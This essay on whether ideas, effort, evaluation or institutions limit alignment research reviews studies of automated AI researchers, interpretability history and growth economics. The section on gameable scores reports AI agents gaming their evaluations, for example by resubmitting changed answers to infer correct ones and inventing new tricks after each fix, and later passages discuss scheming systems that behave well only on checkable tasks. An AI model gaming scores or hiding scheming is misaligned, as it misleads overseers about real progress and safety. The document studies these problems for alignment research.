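This is a CES function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. It matches the earlier formula, 1/(0.5/*I* + 0.5/*L*), if we measure effort *L* as *r*/2 and ideas *I* as *q*/2. Doubling either input raises progress by a third, as it did at σ = 0.5 when the inputs were balanced. Someone with only yearly totals could conclude that ideas and effort always limit progress together, when monthly visits would show that they alternate.

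The share of the cycle that the team spends working also shows how much adding staff would help. If the team works half the time, a 1% increase in staff raises progress by about 0.5%. If it works for 3 months and waits for 9, the same increase raises progress by about 0.25%, while a 1% shorter wait raises it by about 0.75%. Similarly, Trietsch proposed asking how often each resource in a factory is the bottleneck.

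These conclusions depend on what starts the wait. Suppose an insight comes every January whatever the staff do, perhaps because it comes from another field. The same team still works for 6 months, waits for 6 and produces 60 results a year. If it doubles its staff, it finishes in 3 months and waits for 9, so it gets its results sooner but still produces 60 a year. More staff would increase long-run output only in a team that could settle fewer than 5 questions a month, because such a team would never run out of questions.

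An observer couldn't tell from how busy the team is whether its insights depend on its results. Either way, it has a pile of questions in March and nothing to do in September. A visitor in March would probably recommend hiring, but this is good advice only if finishing earlier brings the next insight forward, which it doesn't if insights come every January regardless. The visitor would need to know how the date of the next insight depends on the date of the last result.

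Ideas and effort can also stop taking turns as the constraint if researchers move between agendas. Suppose the team works on two agendas like the one in the table, and turns to the second while it waits for an insight in the first. Each agenda still goes through 6 months of work and 6 months of waiting, but the team is always busy and produces 10 results a month with the same staff. Shorter waits would now add nothing, while doubling the staff would raise output to 13.3 results a month, so effort is the single constraint. A large field whose researchers change subject easily may therefore always look short of people, even if every agenda in it regularly runs out of ideas.

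### What researchers learn by carrying ideas out

Results can unlock new ideas only if carrying out an idea teaches researchers something they couldn't have worked out beforehand. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, using ideas for new ways of prompting language models. The ideas came from an earlier study, in which experts rated proposals by human researchers and by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues asked 43 researchers to choose topics they knew, then gave each of them a random idea from those topics to carry out, without saying whether a human or the AI system had proposed it. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI system.

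The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours each on average. They wrote the code, ran the experiments and described the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
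|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Before anyone had tried the ideas, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, because their scores had fallen much more. The difference in the falls was statistically significant on each measure. But with only 43 ideas, the final scores were too close to show that the human ideas were better.

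Much of the explanation seems to be that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work. Some wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and they noticed problems that were easy to overlook in a proposal, such as missing comparisons or high computing costs. The AI system had also tended to propose studies that were too expensive to run because they used human judges. Researchers replaced these with automatic scoring in six projects, but the main result stayed the same when Si and colleagues left those projects out.

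For individual ideas, the scores before and after were mostly only weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, those first rated most exciting tended to end up rated less exciting than the rest. Some of this could be chance, because each paper had only four or five reviewers, and disagreement between them would weaken the correlation even if experts were good judges of proposals. But anyone who used the first scores to choose which group of ideas to fund would have chosen the AI ideas.

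Testing the ideas was also expensive. Paying the researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus came to about $2,600 per idea, and these ideas were cheap to test because none required training a large model. This supports one argument for turn-taking, that people often can't tell whether an idea is good until somebody has put in the effort. It is also a reason for caution about the many exciting directions that Wen and colleagues see in alignment research.

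The experiment is much weaker evidence on whether results lead to new ideas, because the researchers couldn't improve the method they had been given. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a later study that allowed such improvements, with AI systems doing all the work. The systems proposed changes to the training of small language models, tested them, and used the results to propose more. On one of the two problems, GPT-5 produced better ideas this way than when it proposed the same number without seeing any results.

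The benefit didn't always last. On the other problem, training a model to solve mathematics questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon found that a simpler version of the standard training method worked better, and with some fine-tuning this raised accuracy from 48% to 69.4%. Its later rounds all built on the same discovery and didn't improve on that score. This resembles the lumpy model, with one useful insight followed by a lot of effort that didn't lead to another. But Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding improvements for longer, so how soon the ideas ran out depended on the system.

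### Interpretability since the superposition hypothesis

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside an AI model. Their recent work is a natural place to look for ideas and effort unlocking each other in alignment research, because one hypothesis led to years of work.

An obvious way to study a neural network is to find out what each of its artificial neurons responds to, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) described a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied a possible explanation called the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons. These patterns overlap,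 but this causes little confusion if only a few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that these networks did represent features in this way.

If large models do the same, researchers should look for patterns of activity instead of studying neurons one at a time. They began to do so with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn a large dictionary of patterns and are trained to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a few of them at a time. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues extracted more than 4,000 features from 512 neurons in a very small language model. The following year, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues used dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. Many of the features were easy to interpret, and strengthening one of them made the model talk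 constantly about the Golden Gate Bridge.

Attempts to use these features had mixed results. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a simple classifier trained directly on a model's internal activity detected harmful requests better than one that used features from sparse autoencoders, especially on unfamiliar types of request. The team decided to put less work into sparse autoencoders. In the same month, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used a related method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. They found, for example, that the model often selects possible rhymes before it starts writing a line of poetry.

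In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Going into 2026, their team preferred to work on problems that matter directly for safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on concrete tasks.

This history can be told as ideas and effort taking turns as the limit on progress. An insight in 2022 opened up a programme of work, which for about two years was limited mostly by engineering and computing power. The results then suggested that larger dictionaries would not be enough for some practical purposes, so ideas became the limit again. In the lumpy model, this would be one cycle of about three years.

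This history can also be described as ideas and effort advancing in parallel. Neuroscientists had used similar mathematics since the 1990s, and Yun and colleagues applied a related technique to language models in 2021, before Elhage and colleagues published their study of small networks. While some researchers were scaling up sparse autoencoders, others were redesigning them. After the disappointing results, researchers moved to other questions using methods they already had, rather than waiting for an insight, much like the team that works on two agendas. Parallel progress therefore seems to describe the field better, while turn-taking roughly fits the single programme of finding features with sparse autoencoders.

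Neither reading is strong evidence, because anyone who picks this case already knows how it turned out. The history begins with an idea if it starts in 2022, but with effort if it starts a few years earlier, since people had to look at a lot of neurons before they knew there was anything to explain. Parallel movement is just as easy to find in hindsight, because almost every idea resembles some earlier one. The neuroscience of the 1990s looks like part of this history only because of what people did with it later.

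Some alternation between ideas and effort as the limit would also appear by chance. If a coin toss decided which was the limit in each of 12 months, the limit would change five or six times on average. A forecast, such as a statement in early 2024 that adding engineers would stop helping within a year, would be more convincing. But the case counts against the strict claim that a whole field must alternate between the two, since in March 2025 one group was cutting back on sparse autoencoders after poor results while another was still making discoveries with a closely related method.

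## The view that the limit is evaluation or institutions

A research agenda can have plenty of ideas, and plenty of people or AI agents to try them, and still make little progress because nobody can tell which results are right. Some researchers, including Wen and colleagues, expect the design of evaluations to become the new bottleneck in alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, argues that if agents can run experiments very cheaply, they might make up for a poor sense of which ideas will work by trying many of them, but somebody still has to make sure that the experiments can be trusted.

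### Scores that agents can game

The agents in that study found several ways to raise their numerical score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the model to choose it. On programming questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time, resubmitted, and worked out the correct answer from whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to make the tests difficult to game, but they predicted none of these tricks, and the agents responded to each fix with new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

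Even agents that don't cheat can make a test less informative by using it a lot. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) point out in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that the best of about 150 noisy scores will be too high on average. Suppose all 150 methods are useless and chance typically moves a score by 2 points in either direction. The best method will seem to gain about 5 points. With 1,500 useless methods, the best will seem to gain nearly 7, so ten times the effort raises the best score without making any progress.

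Chen and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. For each type of misbehaviour, their agents tried to improve on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) at once, while another benchmark stayed hidden from them. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap to perfect behaviour on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average is 53%. A method that closes 40% on all three scores 40%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and had an AI monitor read each method's code before training began. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their gains didn't carry over to new situations.

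This suggests a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. This fails where no benchmark exists, because the agents then "have nothing to hill-climb against". Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test for them. Others may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, which would make every attempt slow and expensive to score.

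### Tasks that people judge badly

A harder problem arises when people don't know what a good result looks like. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task doesn't, but it may still be easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which people make systematic errors in judging. Hiring more judges won't help much, because the new judges will tend to make the same mistakes.

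One such task is choosing what to measure. Nobody can safely release a powerful AI system to see whether it does something terrible, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They then have to decide how much they can infer about the powerful system from these substitutes.

Another is combining pieces of evidence that could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose we start by giving a 50% chance that it is scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the ten results together are 1,024 times as likely if the system isn't scheming, and the probability that it is falls to about 0.1%.

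Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system would pass the tests as often as a safe one. The probability of scheming is then about 9%. Ten more papers of the same kind would lower the first estimate to about one in a million, but the correct figure would still be about 9%. The extra papers would make people far more confident without making the system noticeably safer. One experiment that cut the chance that the theory is wrong from 10% to 1% would lower the probability of scheming to about 1%.

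People make mistakes of this kind too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be harder to spot in research by AI agents. Copies of one model share their training, so their errors are more likely to coincide. Developers also train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make errors that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test of scheming in a file called "scheming_test", which would reveal to the model under test that it was being tested.

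Scientists have usually recovered from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, and physicists gave it up because of later experiments and theory. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a company might release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. That is a strong reason to worry about the final decision on whether a system is safe, but a weaker reason to worry about every earlier experiment, since researchers can repeat most of those.

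The argument is also mainly about the future. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many of the errors agents make now are fairly easy to catch. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and checking their agents' methods took far less time than devising them would have.

### How more output can reduce progress

The volume of output alone could still make checking a problem. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents would write about a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. A thousand people reading full time could get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output.

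This comparison probably overstates the problem, because reviewers don't need to read everything an agent writes on the way to a result. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote a short paper about each method before testing it, 1,601 papers in all. At half an hour each, reading them all would take about 800 hours, which a small team could manage. But Lermen also warns that people tend to stop double-checking an automated process after watching it get things right several times.

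Progress then depends on what people do with unchecked results. Suppose 60% of an agenda's finished projects are right. Each right result that people use adds 1 unit of progress, and each wrong one subtracts *h* units. Reviewers can check 50 projects a month and catch every error in them. The table shows monthly progress.

| Projects finished per month | People discard unchecked results | People use them, *h* = 1 | People use them, *h* = 3 |
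|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 150 | 30 | 50 | −30 |

In the last column, doubling the number of projects from 50 to 100 reduces progress to zero. Each unchecked project has a 60% chance of adding 1 unit and a 40% chance of subtracting 3, an average loss of 0.6. More output reduces progress when 0.4*h* is greater than 0.6, that is, when *h* is above 1.5. The figures are the same if the reviewers rush through every project instead, as long as the share of errors they catch falls in proportion to the time they spend on each.

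In the CES function, extra effort never reduces output, though with strict complements it may add nothing. Economists usually assume that a manager with too much of an input can leave some of it unused, as in the column where people discard unchecked results. The assumption fails when people can't tell that a result is unreliable or are too rushed to care.

So the size of *h* matters a great deal. If a training method doesn't work, the next team to try it will probably find out after losing a few weeks. A mistaken conclusion that a dangerous system is safe could do more harm than all the useful results do good. Extra output is therefore much more likely to do harm when it feeds into decisions about releasing AI systems than when it feeds into further experiments.

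The table also shows that at 100 projects a month, evaluation is the single binding constraint in two of three cases. If people discard unchecked results, the capacity to check one more project adds 0.6 units, while one more finished project adds nothing. If people use unchecked results and *h* is 3, the capacity to check one more adds 1.2 units, while one more finished project subtracts 0.6. If they use them and *h* is 1, more checking and more output would both help, because the capacity to check one more adds 0.4 units and one more finished project adds 0.2.

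### Using research to improve evaluation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. Research that aims to improve a number is the easiest to evaluate. What Carlsmith calls normal science is harder, but researchers can test their interpretations with further experiments. Conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for an AI system to be an agent, is the hardest, because people can only think about the answer and argue. People have a fairly poor record of reaching agreement this way, for example in philosophy.

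Carlsmith's plan is to automate the experimental work first and then use it to find better ways to evaluate the conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data. They could then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the system's help, perhaps by listening to two copies of it debate. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help people notice them.

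People can evaluate the process that produced a piece of work as well as the work itself. A detective may believe a suspect's long and consistent alibi partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing one. With AI systems, this means studying how their behaviour carries over from tasks people can check to tasks they can't. For example, if people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a system on the first level and test it on the second, which gives them some evidence about how it will do on the third.

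Bowkis and colleagues see a gap in this last step, because nobody can directly measure whether good behaviour carries over to a task if nobody can tell what good performance on that task is. They add that existing methods of dividing a judgement into easier parts, including debate, have no satisfactory way of recombining the parts when the uncertainties are correlated. Carlsmith accepts that it is unclear how far such methods can go, and that a scheming system could deliberately behave well on tasks that people can check.

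The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments very similar to Carlsmith's, in which non-experts use AI help on tasks that experts can already judge. Their aims also differ. Carlsmith wants to evaluate research at the level of the best human experts, while Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a chain of ever more capable systems, each helping to decide whether its successor is safe. Carlsmith could be right about the first few systems in the chain even if the method eventually fails.

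### A third input or the old dispute

Whether evaluation counts as a third input alongside ideas and effort depends on what is in short supply. If it is time to check results, the shortage is one of effort, since checking is part of carrying out an idea. Suppose a project takes 6 hours to do and 2 hours to check. If everyone can do both jobs, 400 hours produce 50 checked projects and another 400 produce 50 more, so effort is the only limit. If the extra 400 hours come from agents whose checks nobody trusts, they add 66 finished projects but no checked ones. The research agenda is still short of effort, but only of human effort.

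In the LessWrong forum comments on *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one participant wondered whether a good interface could help people get more from the work of many agents. Such an interface would let the scarce kind of effort accomplish more.

In other cases, the limit is a missing idea. Nobody can check for a type of deception until someone has thought of a way to detect it. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck in alignment is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which directions matter. Africa expects AI to help with brainstorming but not, at least within 18 months, to replace human judgement about whether a precise question captures the original concern. Africa therefore concludes that the field should stop funding more capacity to carry projects out. The argument is close to Wentworth's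 claim that very few people can see a way into the hard problems.

Hiring reviewers raises the limit a little at a time, because each hour of a reviewer's time goes into one project. Inventing a good test might remove the limit altogether, since any number of projects can use it.

Evaluation is a separate input only if neither more hours nor a better idea would supply what is missing. Carlsmith mentions that neuroscientists make slower progress because they have limited experimental access to the brain. Alignment researchers can easily experiment on today's AI systems, but not on systems that don't exist yet. If a failure appears only in much more capable systems, the evidence may not be available before someone has to decide whether to build one. In that case, the constraint is a lack of information about the world, and the remedy might be to build such systems more slowly.

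Wen and colleagues seem to mean the second kind of shortage, since they want people to find measures that agents can improve on without exploiting quirks of the data. Lermen's calculation is about the first kind. Much of the talk about evaluation as the new bottleneck is therefore the old dispute in different terms. Bowkis and colleagues come closest to identifying a true third constraint when they say that nobody can safely observe what a misaligned system would do.

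### Institutions

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research. The claim is that the capability of AI systems is what limits the productivity of alignment research, so productivity will rise along with the dangers. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues instead that structural barriers are the principal bottleneck and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity.

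On this view, an agenda could still be stuck even if more capable agents supplied plenty of ideas and effort. The argument is strongest where institutions are slow to build. Suppose a company needs two years to train reviewers and agree on who has the power to stop a release. If it starts only when the critical period begins, and that period lasts less than two years, it will still be unprepared when the period ends, however capable its agents are. But if agents could do much of the reviewing themselves, the company might need less time.

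The table above gives one example of what an institution can do. The column for discarding unchecked results and the column for using them when *h* is 3 have the same projects, reviewers and error rate. They differ only in whether people follow a rule against using unchecked results. At 100 projects a month, the rule raises progress from 0 to 30 when *h* is 3. But when *h* is 1, it lowers progress from 40 to 30, because people discard results that are worth using despite the errors.

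Experiments with groups of AI agents also suggest that how much institutions help depends on the circumstances. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) reports that a group can have enough intelligence and information and still fail to act on what its members know. Better institutions helped more than extra intelligence when they fixed a structural problem that capability alone didn't. But penalties had no effect when nobody could observe the violations, and capable models sometimes did without an institution what it would otherwise have done for them. Several of the settings were deliberately artificial, so the results are weak evidence of how large these effects would be in a real laboratory.

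It is also awkward to call an institution an input, because a rule about what reviewers may approve doesn't come in units that a funder can add, as reviewers do. The rule instead changes the production function, which is how much progress a given amount of ideas, effort and checking produces. Two laboratories with identical staff, agents and ideas could therefore have different binding constraints if only one of them lets people use unchecked results.

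## Whether more effort can produce better ideas

Asking whether ideas or effort limit an agenda only makes sense if one can vary without the other, which is doubtful if researchers can find ideas by working for them. Suppose an agenda needs a new idea, and its researchers find one for every 200 hours they spend looking. The agenda is then short of 200 hours of effort, and calling it short of ideas adds nothing. But if looking doesn't help, as Basov and colleagues assume, ideas are a separate input that hiring more researchers can't supply. Economists who study long-run growth usually assume that looking helps, and recent experiments with AI agents give some indication of how much.

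### The law of idea production

Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares research to making cars: more car workers produce more cars, and more researchers produce more ideas. The law of idea production puts this into a formula:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

*A* is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by the productivity it makes possible, and *R* is the number of researchers. New ideas depend on both research effort and existing knowledge.

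The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which the stock of ideas grows. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because some of the new researchers repeat what others are doing. With the same λ, a thousand times as many researchers would produce ideas only about 32 times as fast.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is positive and the number of researchers stays the same, the stock of knowledge grows by a smaller percentage each year. If β is between 0 and 1, existing knowledge still helps researchers add more to the stock each year, but not enough to keep the percentage growth constant. If β is above 1, they add less each year, perhaps because the easy discoveries are gone.

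Assuming λ is 1, Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of about 3 for the American economy, 0.2 for the density of computer chips, and 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans. If each field permanently doubled its number of researchers, its stock of ideas would grow twice as fast at first and then slow down again. In the long run, the stock would be 2^(λ/β) times what it would otherwise have been, which is 32 times for chips, but only 1.26 times for the economy and about 1.1 times for corn and soybeans.

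It is hard to tell from past data whether duplication or rising difficulty causes a low growth rate. When growth is steady, it equals λ/β times the growth rate of the number of researchers, so we can estimate only the ratio of the two exponents from the data. For the American economy, a λ of 0.5 and a β of 1.5 would fit about as well as 1 and 3. The distinction matters to anyone planning to run thousands of AI agents at once, because better coordination can reduce duplication but can't reverse the rise in difficulty.

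The law also counts a better researcher as several ordinary ones. In an example from Jones, each year of education raises a researcher's productivity by 5%, so a researcher with 20 years of education is as productive as about 2.7 uneducated ones. Wentworth would presumably object that no number of typical researchers can replace one who sees how to approach a hard problem. If so, *R* should count only researchers who can do that, and hiring anyone else would leave it unchanged.

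### The best of many tries

The law of idea production suits a field where many small improvements add up, but an alignment agenda may depend much more on the single best idea anyone finds. The economist Samuel Kortum proposed a model of this in 1997, and *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) extends it. In the model, each try produces an idea of random quality, and people use only the best one so far. The value of more tries depends on how common extremely good ideas are, which is described by the upper tail of the distribution.

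After *K* tries, the best idea is typically so good that only about one try in *K* would beat it. This is enough to work out how fast the best idea improves:

- With a heavy tail, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds *x* is *x*^(−α). Setting this equal to 1/*K* gives *x* = *K*^(1/α), so the best idea improves as a power of the number of tries. Kortum assumed a tail of this kind, which statisticians call a Pareto tail.
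- With an exponential tail, the chance is e^(−*x*), which gives *x* = log *K* (the natural logarithm).

The table compares the two, with α = 3 for the heavy tail.

| Tries | Best idea with a heavy tail | Best idea with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 46 | 11.5 |

Going from 100 tries to 100,000 makes the best idea only 2.5 times as good if the tail of the distribution of idea quality is exponential. If the tail is heavy, the gain depends on its exponent, α. The best idea becomes 1,000 times as good if α is 1, ten times as good if α is 3, and about three times as good if α is 6.

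Existing ideas may not reveal whether the tail is heavy or exponential. After 100 tries, the tenth-best idea would typically have a quality of 2.2 with the heavy tail and 2.3 with the exponential one, so even the top ten would look nearly the same. The difference becomes clear only among ideas that nobody has had yet. Someone who expects a thousand times more agents to find a breakthrough is therefore making an assumption about the tail's shape that existing ideas may not confirm.

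Records become rarer at the same rate whether the tail is heavy or exponential. After *K* tries, the chance that the next one beats all the others is about 1 in *K*, so going from 100 tries to 100,000 produces about seven records. With the heavy tail, each record is typically about 40% better than the last. With the exponential tail, each record adds about 1 to the quality, which is a smaller and smaller percentage improvement.

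Jones shows that an exponential tail needn't stop growth if ideas are combinations of ingredients. If a recipe can include or leave out each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^*N* recipes. The logarithm of this number is proportional to *N*, so doubling the number of ingredients makes the best recipe about twice as good. This works only if researchers can evaluate every recipe, which they can't do in Weitzman's model. Jones's model also shows how an insight can be worth an enormous amount of effort, since one new ingredient doubles the number of recipes and ten multiply it by about 1,000.

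With Kortum's heavy tail, a constant number of valuable new ideas per year is enough for steady growth, but with a thin tail, such as the exponential one, the number has to keep rising. Jones finds that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially, which is some evidence for a thin tail. This evidence is about the economy as a whole, and a particular research problem could have a very different tail.

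These formulas also assume that each try is independent. Agents that copy each other get fewer independent tries from the same effort, while agents that learn from their failures should do better than the formulas predict. Both happened in the experiments with automated alignment researchers.

### Nine agents and two researchers

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model has to train a stronger one. This is a stand-in for people training AI systems more capable than they are. In the main version, the weak model judged which of two chat replies was better, and it was often wrong. The aim was to use these judgements to make the strong model almost as accurate as if it had learned from correct answers.

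The score was the share of the performance gap between the weak and strong models that was recovered. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% if trained on correct answers, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered half of the gap. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then recovered 97% in five more days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

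The agents worked far more hours than the researchers, who would have worked 112 hours in total at eight hours a day. The agents also started with the researchers' code and could invent new methods, while the researchers tuned old ones. So the experiment shows that many hours of agents' work can produce very good methods for this problem, but not that an hour of an agent's time produces better ideas than an hour of a researcher's.

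Several of the methods were fairly simple. One recovered 68% of the gap by training the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, and then on all of them. Another recovered 78% by estimating when the weak model was likely to be wrong, combining its judgements with the strong model's own guesses, and updating both after each round of training. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail. They described a few of the methods as alien, including one that kept only the examples whose labels fitted the way the strong model internally grouped similar examples. Most of the methods combine known techniques, so they are probably closer to well-chosen directions than to the kind of insight Ngo was asking for.

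The agents used more than scores to guide their search. If a training run fails because of one badly chosen setting, an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again, whereas a search based only on scores may abandon the whole approach. Wen and colleagues also found that agents did better when nobody prescribed their steps. These agents ran small experiments to test an assumption before they committed to a full training run.

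Duplicated effort was a bigger problem. To reduce it, each agent in the run that recovered 97% was given its own starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some examples more weight. A second team of nine agents, without assigned directions, converged on methods such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. That team scored lower, though still almost three times as high as the researchers, according to Anthropic. In the law of idea production, assigning directions raised λ because the nine agents repeated less of each other's work.

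The methods only partly carried over to other problems. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to judging mathematics and programming answers. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made the programming results worse.

They also tried the method that had recovered 78% of the gap on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It gained half a point, which could easily have been chance. They didn't try the method that had recovered 97%. The one they tried relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were too weak in the new setting. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of getting those guesses from the model would have helped. Even so, the agents had searched for whatever worked on two small models and one set of examples, so it isn't surprising that some of what they found worked only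 there.

### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

Chen and colleagues compared agents' ideas with human ones more directly. They studied ten common alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users rather than telling the truth) and jailbreaks (giving in to prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training). For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing methods and testing them on a small model. Each test took about half an hour of training on one graphics processor (GPU). For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further tests still worked on larger models.

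For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero.

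The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' score is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 scores for each failure. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

The number of tries alone could explain the agents' success, even if their ideas were no better on average than the human ones. For each failure, there were about four human ideas and 150 agent methods. If the quality of both followed the same distribution, the best of these 154 would come from an agent about 97% of the time, and agents would have the best idea for all seven failures more than 80% of the time.

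But agents can try many more ideas for the same money. Chen and colleagues could run five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each and get about 150 ideas, which the agents also tested, for $960, excluding the hardware for training. One untested human idea cost up to $1,200, for eight hours of a researcher's time.

In 30 new runs, the agents each received one human idea as a starting point. They had to carry it out faithfully before trying to improve it, but they could drop it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs on the same failures, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents on the same team different human ideas didn't help either.

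The agents still had human ideas to draw on. Before they began, four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote a guide to the main methods, including instructions for reproducing them. Both groups of runs used this survey, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the experiment tests only whether a person should choose the starting point. When they removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to perfect behaviour instead of 29%, though this compares only single runs. One more human idea added close to nothing for agents that already had a literature to draw on, but it might have added a lot for agents that had none.

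The agents might also have found some of the human ideas on their own. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method shared the same core approach of training the model to answer under pressure as honestly as it does without pressure.

With extra effort, the agents could also find more original ideas, but these weren't reliably better. In two extra runs, they could pursue a method only if another AI model judged it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. These methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the benchmarks. In simulated conversations that tried to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

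Chen and colleagues had more success than Wen and colleagues with a production model. They had Claude Sonnet 5 design training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. One likely reason they did better than Wen and colleagues is that Sonnet 5 searched directly on the large model, whereas Wen and colleagues transferred a method from a small one. The result covers only the ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

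### Why assigned directions helped in only one study

Assigned directions helped a lot in the experiment by Wen and colleagues but made no difference in the one by Chen and colleagues. This may be partly because they assigned different things. Wen and colleagues used vague directions, mainly to keep their agents from working on the same thing. Chen and colleagues assigned specific ideas, and Wen and colleagues had also found that specific ideas written in advance worked badly. If so, both studies suggest that agents do better when they work out the details themselves.

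Keeping agents apart may also have mattered less for the ten alignment failures. The agents chose similar methods there too. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it to prefer good answers over bad ones. But Chen and colleagues found no link between the diversity of ideas and the improvement in scores. Choosing similar methods does little harm if those methods are good, and the agents had probably found a good one through the survey. It does more harm on a problem like weak-to-strong supervision, where the best existing method recovered only 23% of the gap.

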